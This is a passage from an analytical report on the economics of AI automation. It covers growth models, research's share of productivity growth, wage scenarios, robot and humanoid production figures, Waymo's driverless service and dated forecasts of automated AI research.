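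The gain is smaller if people want the sector's product in fixed proportion to everything else. In an economy of 100,000 workers with 200 in this sector, the improvement would let 20 people do the work of 200, and the other 180 could produce something else. Total output would rise by about 0.18%. Even infinite productivity in the sector would free only 200 workers, so the gain could never be much more than 0.2%.

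The two answers differ because they treat the sector's share of spending differently. With fixed proportions, the share falls from 0.2% to 0.02% as the product gets cheaper, so each further improvement matters less. The gain is 0.46% if people buy so much more at the lower price that the share stays the same. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the gain is between the two, at 0.27%.

Computers have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, show that information technology's share of the American economy has stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% since the mid-1980s. Computers spread to almost every workplace in that time, but their prices fell fast enough to keep the share in that range.

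Even infinite productivity adds little to output if it is confined to a small part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, since software makes up about 2% of the economy. If all desk work, which they take to be a third of the economy, became infinitely productive, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

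That last figure assumes that the displaced office workers add nothing elsewhere. If the economy could use all the freed resources equally well in the remaining tasks, the gain would be almost 80%. A country can easily find other work for the 180 people in our small sector, but it would struggle to do so for everyone who works at a desk.

These calculations hold the methods of every other sector fixed, so they don't fit research, which changes those methods. Any number of companies can use the same algorithm at once, whereas a restaurant meal feeds one person. Suppose that tenfold research productivity raised productivity growth across the economy by half a percentage point a year. The first year's gain alone would exceed the 0.46% from Hulten's rule, and the second year would add more. Unlike restaurant meals, research can also speed up further research.

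### How much growth comes from research

The half-point in that example was an assumption, and Erdil and Barnett think people overestimate how much research contributes to growth. In an article for Epoch AI, they estimate that research and development added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, half from private companies' research and half from publicly funded research. Output per unit of labour grew by 1.9% a year over that period, so research accounts for about a fifth of the growth. Extra buildings and equipment account for about half, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

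They then compare research with labour in general. A 1% rise in all labour input raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as a 1% rise in research would. They conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work, though they accept that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

The percentages they compare are of different amounts of labour. According to Epoch AI's article, the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Increasing all labour by 1% therefore takes about 20 times as many AI workers as increasing research labour by 1%. The table applies their figures to AI workforces of different sizes, measured against today's spending on researchers.

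| Size of the AI workforce | Extra output if it all does research | Extra output if it all does other work |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to today's researchers | 9% | 3% |
| 20 times as large | 44% | 52% |
| 200 times as large | 89% | 322% |

On these figures, a small AI workforce is more useful in research and a large one in ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right that most of the value will eventually come from ordinary work, even if research is the best use of the first capable systems. The calculation is very rough. It assumes that both relationships hold over enormous increases, that extra researchers need no extra equipment, and that society can wait years for the results. It also counts the benefit to everyone. Companies keep only part of the value of their discoveries, so they may prefer ordinary work even when research would do more good.

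One objection is that the historical data understate the value of research, because its benefits spread to people who didn't pay for it. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research caused all productivity growth, 1% more research would raise output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour. Their reply holds for equal percentage increases. But for equal numbers of AI workers, using 0.3 in the calculation above means research would add more than ordinary work in all three rows.

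The estimate also treats investment in equipment as separate from research, although companies often buy new equipment because research has made it worth buying. If the stock of capital keeps pace with output, a 1% rise in productivity eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7% (1 ÷ 0.6). Research's contribution then rises from 0.4 to 0.67 percentage points, or from a fifth of the growth to about a third.

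The most important objection is that AI research can produce systems that automate ordinary work, such as bookkeeping, whereas the historical figures cover research on everything from medicines to tyres. The output of a bookkeeping system would count as broad automation even though research made it possible, so automating research and automating ordinary work are partly two stages of the same process. Automating AI research could therefore still matter a lot, even if Erdil and Barnett are right that AI will affect the economy mainly through widespread use.

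### Why growth speeds up slowly when most tasks are automated

To study how automation has raised growth in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did in each decade. On this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official data and found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

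They argue that a company gains almost nothing at the moment it replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two first cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines would have helped less and less, because the tasks still done by people would have limited output.

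These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements, which the slides call a "heroic measurement". If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The growth lost by stopping in 1950 goes from 57% to 134% as the assumed elasticity rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

In their model, when capital's share of income is stable and other sources of productivity growth are negligible:

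growth in income per person = *h* + *x*/(1 − *s*)

Here *h* is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution. With *x* at 1.7% and *s* at 0.3, automation adds about 2.4 percentage points to annual growth. The formula does not include the share of tasks already automated, so an economy can be 81% automated and still grow slowly if machines take over the remaining tasks slowly. At 1.7% a year, going from 81% to 90% would take 38 years.

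Growth speeds up only if *x* rises. In the simulations, *x* rises gradually as automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. In the scenario that continues past trends, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as computers have. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This scenario starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the normal rate, so its dates are best treated as illustrations.

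The estimates changed between the January slides and the March paper. The table compares the main scenario in each. Gains are relative to a future in which growth stays constant.

| Version | Elasticity | Gain in 2040 | Gain in 2060 | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | 4% | 19% | Rises without limit |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | 3% | 13% | Approaches 19% a year, very slowly |

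The January figures are therefore out of date, though commentators have repeated them. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites the 4% gain by 2040 as an example of how little economists expect from AI. The March figures are marked as preliminary and may already be out of date too. In July, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) described a version of the paper whose fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040.

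Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, mainly because automation could come sooner than Charles Jones assumes. Coey traces the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes the "weak links", the slow tasks that hold back everything else. History supports the economists on this point, but no past technology could take over most office tasks within a few years. If a technology did that, *x* would be far above 1.7%, and the same formula would give much faster growth.

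The simulations also can't represent AI research being automated first. In the model, research uses the same mix of goods as all other production, so any advance in automation affects both at once. AI research could therefore accelerate quickly even if the wider economy does so slowly.

Such a laboratory could be dangerous even if economic growth stayed slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner. AI has to take over nearly all the weak links to raise growth much, but an attacker might do great damage with AI that excels only at software, because breaking into the financial system would disrupt everything that depends on it.

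### When wages keep rising and when they collapse

Automation can raise the pay of people whose work machines can't do, because it makes the things that complement their work more plentiful. It can also lower pay by pushing displaced workers into the same few jobs. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine which effect is stronger as AI approaches the ability to do every human task.

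One way to model automation is to rank tasks by complexity, measured roughly by the computing power a machine would need for each, and assume that AI masters ever more complex ones. If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, some work always remains for people. Whether that work supports high wages depends on how thick the tail of the distribution of task complexity is. If the tail is thick, many tasks are far more complex than anything AI can yet do, so each advance automates only a small share of the remaining tasks.

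Wages then depend on a race between automation and investment. Let *a* be the share of remaining human tasks automated each year, *g* the long-run growth rate of capital, and *s* the elasticity of substitution:

- If *a* is at most (1 − *s*)*g*, wages grow at *a*/(1 − *s*).
- If *a* is above (1 − *s*)*g* but no higher than *g*, wages grow at (*g* − *a*)/*s*.
- If *a* is above *g*, a worker eventually earns no more than the machine that could replace her, and wages stop growing.

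Korinek and Suh illustrate their model with values that imply a *g* of 18% and an *s* of 0.5:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 14% | 8% |
| 20% | 0%, after wages fall to the machine's level |

Up to a point, faster automation raises wages, because capital is plentiful and human work is scarce. Beyond that point, workers crowd into the remaining tasks faster than investors can build the machines that make those tasks valuable. That point depends on how fast capital can grow, and 18% a year is far above anything rich countries have experienced.

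If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse, however much people save. Wages can start to fall before the last task is automated. In a simulation where full automation takes five years, the fall comes after about three. Output grows enormously, but almost all the income goes to the owners of capital. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but leaves a long tail of other tasks. Wages collapse at first, then begin to recover after about nine years, once there is enough capital to make human labour scarce again.

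Automating AI research alone would cause none of this, because the laboratory staff it displaced would be too few to add much competition for other jobs. It becomes relevant when the resulting AI systems take over office work. Physical jobs could then form the tail of unautomated work for as long as robots can't do them.

Scarce land or minerals worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh assume that such a resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even if some tasks always remain for humans. Automated research improves the outlook because new technology can raise the value of everyone's work. They model the two effects separately, so they can't say which would be larger.

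### What automating research adds

The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) compares automating research with automating production. If machines can do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, growth rises dramatically even if people still do all the research. Automating research alone has a less certain effect, because people still have to turn each discovery into goods.

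In the standard model they use, technology improves at a rate proportional to:

*A*^(−*β*) × *R*^*λ*

*A* is the level of technology and *R* is research effort. A high *β* means that ideas quickly get harder to find, and a low *λ* means that extra researchers mostly duplicate one another's work. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the return to research, the *r* in the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration. An influential estimate of this ratio, averaged over the economy, is about a third. At that value, automating research raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to a half. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. If the population is constant, growth eventually stops.

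Growth could be very fast for a time before settling at that low rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months, and at that rate would reach 100 million in less than three years. Spending on information-processing equipment is below 2% of American output, which leaves room for it to grow. The fast growth might also lead to machines that automate production, in which case it would last.

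The average for the economy may also be a poor guide to AI. The return is probably above 1 for AI software, as Forethought concluded, and the review cites evidence that it is about 5 for semiconductors. These estimates leave out help from other industries, and AI researchers might eventually need information that only a growing economy can generate. Faster research might also discourage investment, since each invention would earn profits for a shorter time before a better one replaced it.

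Automating some production would make it easier for automated research to set off explosive growth. Suppose machines do all the research, and output responds to capital in proportion to capital's share of income. By Trammell and Korinek's condition, growth becomes explosive if that share is above 1 − *λ*/*β*. If *λ*/*β* is one-third, the threshold is two-thirds. Another estimate in the review adjusts for the fall in researchers' average ability as their number grows. It puts *λ*/*β* at three-fifths, which lowers the threshold to 40%. Both estimates are reasonable, and capital's share of income in American private business, 42% in 2023, was far below the first threshold and slightly above the second. The true threshold is probably higher in both cases, because the condition assumes that capital can replace labour more easily than most evidence suggests.

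### Whether partly automated research is a special case

Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work in an accounting firm and 80% of the work in an AI laboratory. In both, the remaining 20% slows down the rest. The accounting firm can now prepare accounts more cheaply, which saves its clients a similar amount every year. The laboratory, however, finds better algorithms that every copy of its AI can use, including the copies that do research.

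Partly automated AI research differs in kind from partly automated accounting because its product can improve the research process itself, even though research also has bottlenecks. Chip design and some software tools share this property, so AI research is an extreme case but not the only one. Runaway growth isn't guaranteed, because the feedback may be too weak to sustain itself.

A laboratory can also automate its remaining tasks much faster than an economy can, because it can change how it works by updating software, while most of the economy would also have to replace equipment, retrain staff and rewrite rules. If a laboratory halved the human share of its work every year, its research output would grow about 2.7-fold a year under Jones and Tonetti's formula, assuming an elasticity of 0.3 and enough computing power to keep up. Private business automated about 1.7% of its remaining tasks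 a year, which by the same formula added 2.4 percentage points to annual growth.

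## How long robots and adoption would take

An AI system that could do every desk job would still need a robot to rewire a house, and the robot's owner would need permission to use it and a customer who trusted it. The time between automating AI research and automating the wider economy therefore depends on how fast companies can build machines for physical work and how fast others adopt technology that works.

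### Why physical work has its own long tail

An electrician rewiring an old house may find a pipe where she meant to run a cable and have to feed the cable around it by touch. Nobody has published the movements and forces in an electrician's hands, so robot companies have to record such data themselves. They usually have a person steer a robot through a task many times, then train a model to imitate the recordings.

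Simulation could replace some of this recording, since a simulated robot can practise around the clock without breaking anything. But simulators still reproduce contact, friction and soft materials poorly. If the real cable is slightly stiffer than the simulated one, it may catch on the edge of the hole, and the robot won't have learned what to do. Even car makers, whose factories are tightly controlled, still have people assemble wiring harnesses largely by hand because cables have no fixed shape.

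Factory engineers avoid most surprises by delivering each part to the same place at the same angle, but nobody can standardize existing houses this way. Mistakes also do more damage than in software. A coding agent that breaks a program can usually restore the previous version, but a robot that drills through a water pipe floods the kitchen, and a loose electrical connection may start a fire two years later.

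Adding a thousand robot electricians also means building a thousand machines, each with its own motors, gears and batteries. By contrast, a laboratory with spare chips can start a thousand more copies of an AI researcher in minutes.

Software may be a bigger obstacle than the robots' bodies. People can already steer robots through many tasks that the robots cannot do alone, and people with simple hook prostheses weld and do farm work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more pessimistic about hands, because human dexterity relies on about 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of the hand, which current robots don't try to reproduce. Both views can be right about different jobs. A factory can be arranged so that a crude gripper is good enough, but our electrician depends on touch when she works behind a wall.

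### What robots do in late 2026

Robots are most reliable where engineers have made the work uniform. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts five million industrial robots, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. They mostly weld, lift and assemble by repeating preprogrammed movements, and setting one up can cost several times as much as the robot arm. The federation gives a global average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees, so people still far outnumber robots even in manufacturing.

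Mobile robots are spreading too. According to the International Federation of Robotics, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, such as moving goods around a warehouse.

Humanoid robots come closest to a general-purpose physical worker, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, over 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese suppliers. World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026) reports a count of more than 40,000 from another Chinese body.

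The robotics federation counted about 7,000 humanoid sales in 2025, while Counterpoint counted 16,000 installations. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a humanoid. Both include robots with a human-like torso on wheels, but the federation leaves out consumer and military models.

Few of these machines do ordinary work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026:

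| Use | Share of humanoids shipped |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% |
| Producing data and research | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

Counterpoint counted about 3,900 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in six months. Factories install about 300,000 conventional robots in the same time. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, says carmakers are testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids in their plants (Reuters, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*).

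Little had changed by the third quarter. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports another 16,000 humanoid robot shipments, with most of the growth in theme parks, shops and reception desks. One maker, Galbot, had moved a robot pharmacy project from trials into daily operation. Counterpoint described factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage and expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

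Counterpoint earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of humanoid robot installations in 2027, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. That now looks optimistic, because manufacturing and logistics together made up less than 18% in the first half of 2026, and their share would have to quadruple within about a year.

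All these figures count robots, not how well they work. The evidence about their skill comes mainly from demonstrations. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of manipulation challenges that he thought were beyond current systems. The company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within months, and he has since set harder ones that nobody has completed. This is fast progress, but a buyer can't judge from a successful video how often the robot fails.

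### The case of driverless cars

Driving is the physical job that AI has come closest to taking over in public, and it took a long time:

- **2005:** Five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA. None had finished the previous year's race.
- **2009:** Google started the project that became Waymo.
- **2015:** A blind man rode through Austin alone in one of Google's cars.
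- **2018:** Waymo launched a paid service in Phoenix, usually with an employee at the wheel.
- **2020:** Waymo opened rides without an employee in the car to the public in Phoenix.
- **2024:** By May, Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week.
- **2026:** Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

It took 15 years to get from the desert race to a driverless service that anyone in one city could use. Six years later, in October 2026, Waymo still had only 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Ramirez in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. They cover about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, or roughly one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive.

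Most of the cars are also in a few places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) lists, in a breakdown from September, more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. These three areas had about 70% of the fleet, while Denver and San Antonio had dozens of cars each.

Where Waymo's cars operate, they appear to be much safer than human drivers. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. The figures cover 271.3 million miles in five cities up to June 2026. Waymo supplied them and chose how to make the comparison, but the difference is too large for a modest bias to explain.

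Data from California's regulator give a more independent measure of the service's size. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September. It also finds that the cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles, so the taxi service can be inefficient even if the cars drive well.

People also remain on call to help driverless cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They don't watch the cars continuously. They give advice when a car's software requests it in an ambiguous situation, and the software can reject the advice.

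Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week, so even if the staff were never idle, they had less than two minutes per ride on average. This leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars, but it means the staff could not have been secretly driving all the cars.

How often the cars request remote help is unknown. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to tell the senator. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. Human supervision can therefore cause mistakes as well as catch them. Tesla's remote staff have more control than Waymo's and can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

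The number of remote staff that driverless cars need can depend on the law as much as on the technology. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, though they have since relaxed the rule. Under such a rule, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty in February for the same cars, instead of 70.

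### What research can learn from driving

A car that could drive itself on 99% of journeys would still need a driver, because nobody could know in advance which journeys it would fail to handle. An AI researcher that usually works well but occasionally ruins a large training run would need human supervision for the same reason. In both cases, the last human job may be helping many machines with rare problems.

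Proving that failures are rare enough also takes time in both fields. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are no deadlier, a company would need to drive them about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo needed years of public service to drive that far.

Most research failures, however, are common and do little harm. At its reported crash rate, Waymo has about 34 injury crashes a quarter to learn from. If a laboratory's agents do 10,000 tasks a day and fail at 1% of them, the laboratory has 100 failures a day to study. It can also rerun a failed task under identical conditions, whereas a driving company can only approximate a crash in simulation.

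An AI laboratory can give an improved research agent to every team on the same day, and it doesn't need a regulator's permission to let the agent run small experiments. Waymo's robotaxis take longer to introduce because the company has to map each city, buy cars, find depots and satisfy local authorities. In a new country, it starts with human drivers. El Español reports that Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

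The driving timeline is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take to automate ordinary research, but a better one for the few decisions where mistakes are expensive. It is most useful for other physical work, though it may overestimate the time needed for jobs in closed factories and underestimate it for our electrician, who has to handle objects that a car only has to avoid.

### How far AI has spread outside the laboratories

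Desk work needs no robots, but AI has spread through it slowly too. In US Census Bureau surveys, about 18% of businesses said they used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve instead, it will reach 50% in late 2029. These figures count any firm that says it uses AI, even if it hasn't automated anybody's job.

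Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were extending their use of AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Profits can stay flat for several reasons. The agents may not be good enough. They may work well in firms that haven't yet changed anything else, so a report that takes ten minutes to write still waits two weeks for approval. Or they may save money that competition forces firms to pass on to customers, so the effect of AI doesn't appear in profits.

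The cause of a delay affects the order of automation because better AI removes some delays much faster than others. If AI can't do a firm's accounts, a better model may solve the problem within months. If the model can do them but can't reach the firm's records, somebody has to connect the systems, and AI can help with that. If the law requires a qualified person to sign the accounts, a better model won't remove that requirement.

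Comparing firms that have access to similar AI helps show whether adoption is held back by what AI can't yet do or by how slowly firms reorganise. AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's own research, while most American businesses use no AI, even though Anthropic sells models to other companies. Some of that difference arises because AI is unusually well suited to coding. But the software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output per developer within a year after its chief technology officer demanded it, which suggests that determined managers can reorganise quickly when AI already suits the work.

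Lack of trust can slow adoption of even a product that works. A passenger can judge a driverless taxi after a few rides, and a bad ride usually does little harm. A homeowner can't see whether a robot has wired the house safely, so she must rely on an inspector, an insurer or, once thousands of other customers have used the robot, their experience.

### Whether automated researchers would shorten the wait

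Automated AI researchers could start working on robots as soon as they had finished with the laboratory's own problems, or earlier. Building better simulators mostly takes programming and physics, which AI is already fairly good at. Once one robot has learned a skill, its owner can copy the software to every robot of the same design. The five million industrial robots already in factories could then do more varied work without being replaced, although many would need cameras or different grippers.

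AI would also not have to automate every physical job to make robots plentiful. Using robots to build more robots requires mines, metalworks, power plants and factories, but not restaurants or hospitals. In one breakdown of the tasks in these heavy industries, more than half would either disappear or could be done without a body, and about a third would need movement and hands. About half of that manual work takes place in factories, where robots already perform best.

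How fast could production grow? The table converts published figures into doubling times.

| Product | Earlier figure | Later figure | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, International Federation of Robotics | About 600,000 in 2025 | 806,000 in 2029 (forecast) | 9 years |
| Humanoids, Counterpoint | 16,000 in 2025 | 50,000 in 2026 (forecast) | 7 months |
| Humanoids, Bank of America | 90,000 in 2026 (forecast) | 1.2 million in 2030 (forecast) | 13 months |

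Bank of America's estimate for 2026 was probably too high, since Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 in the first nine months. The research firm IDC has a lower forecast for 2030. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) reports that IDC raised its forecast for that year by half, to 750,000 shipments, and that the average price of a humanoid fell from $37,000 to $29,600.

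Even if production doubles every year, building a large robot workforce from such a small start takes a while. If factories ship 750,000 humanoids in 2030 and double their output each year after that, the total will pass the 170 million workers in the American labour force in 2037, ignoring breakdowns. If each robot does the work of four people by running day and night, the robots will match that labour force in 2035. If production instead doubles every six months from 2030, the total will reach 170 million robots in 2034.

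Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that production could grow much faster than in the past. At first, AI would direct human workers through headsets or phones, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Later, robots would do the manual work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that if AI did all the thinking and physical technology stayed at its current level, robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. Much smaller machines might eventually do so in days or weeks, but nobody knows how to build them.

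Yearly doubling of output is both a common market forecast for humanoids and an estimate of what a fully automated industry could sustain. Humanoid makers can double their output now because they buy only a tiny share of what existing suppliers produce. But a robot economy that doubled every year would also have to double its mines, steelworks and power stations.

Converting existing factories could speed up early robot production. The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year. If a tenth of that capacity made one robot in place of each vehicle, it would produce 9 million robots a year, twelve times IDC's forecast for 2030. But car plants aren't equipped to make thousands of small precision gears and motors, and the supply of those parts could then limit production.

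Chan and colleagues accept that AI might greatly speed up technological progress, but say that scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation could still slow it. In issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark expects similar delays where digital work depends on the physical world, as in trials of new drugs.

The effect of these delays depends on how much of the total time they take up. Suppose a robot electrician would take 12 years to develop and introduce without automated research: five years for design and software, three for building factories, and four for trials and approvals. If AI eliminated the design and software time, the total would fall to seven years. If it also halved the time for the other two stages, the total would fall to three and a half. The calculation resembles Amdahl's law, but the slow steps here include waiting for concrete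 to set and checking that the robot's wiring doesn't cause house fires.

Automated researchers could shorten some of those steps without making physical processes faster. A better simulator might replace most test installations, or a better design might use standard parts. A government could also approve robots sooner in wartime or to keep up with a rival. But early approval would increase the risk, because the evidence about rare failures would still be missing.

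### What the dated forecasts imply

Forecasts of automated AI research mostly fall in this decade, while forecasts of general automation mostly fall much later. Subtracting one from the other is misleading because few people have made both forecasts using comparable definitions.

OpenAI and Clark have given dates for research but not for the whole economy. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, covers both. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) about work that is mainly non-physical. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about tasks and occupations of every kind.

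| Source | What happens | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers | 2027, in the scenario |
| OpenAI | The company has an automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a goal |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does research projects that take months | Mid-2028, from tentative extrapolations |
| Clark | AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | At least 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
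| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, asking about tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, asking about occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

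The dates for the two surveys are medians. Even the forecasts about research describe different achievements. OpenAI's automated researcher could work alongside people, and an AI that does months-long projects might still need someone to choose them. Clark's definition excludes human involvement, but it describes what AI could do, not what companies actually do with it, so a company might keep its staff even if research were automatable in his sense. He expects the first successful example within a year or two, using a model well behind the frontier, because frontier models are expensive and still depend on a lot of human work.

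OpenAI's goal for automating AI research is 22 years earlier than the experts' median date, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for AI mastering every non-physical profession. But no single forecaster predicted that gap. OpenAI set its date to motivate itself, while the survey's date comes from a panel that includes many sceptics. An expert who expects AI to master every non-physical profession by 2050 might expect automated AI research in 2030 or in 2049.

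The year by which the experts give AGI an even chance of existing is also somewhat later than 2050. The 2050 date assumes that AGI, as the survey defines it, will exist before 2100, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. On the other hand, the institute has found that the typical expert underestimates progress on benchmarks. The survey's definition leaves out electricians' work, so many physical jobs might remain even in 2050.

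The wording of a question can greatly affect forecasts. In AI Impacts' survey, the median forecast for machines that could do every occupation was 69 years later than for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though the second kind of machine could presumably do every occupation too. Respondents may have thought of different obstacles when the question mentioned whole jobs. Delays in adoption don't plausibly explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do. The survey also predates most of the recent progress in AI research.

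*AI 2027* gives the clearest estimate of the gap because the same people wrote the whole timeline. In its more dangerous ending, AI surpasses human researchers in 2027 and a robot economy covers large areas by early 2030, within about three years. The group has revised its dates several times since publication. The three-year gap assumes that superhuman AI can organise a huge industrial expansion with government support. If production only doubled every year from IDC's forecast for 2030, there would still be far too few robots by then to do most physical work.
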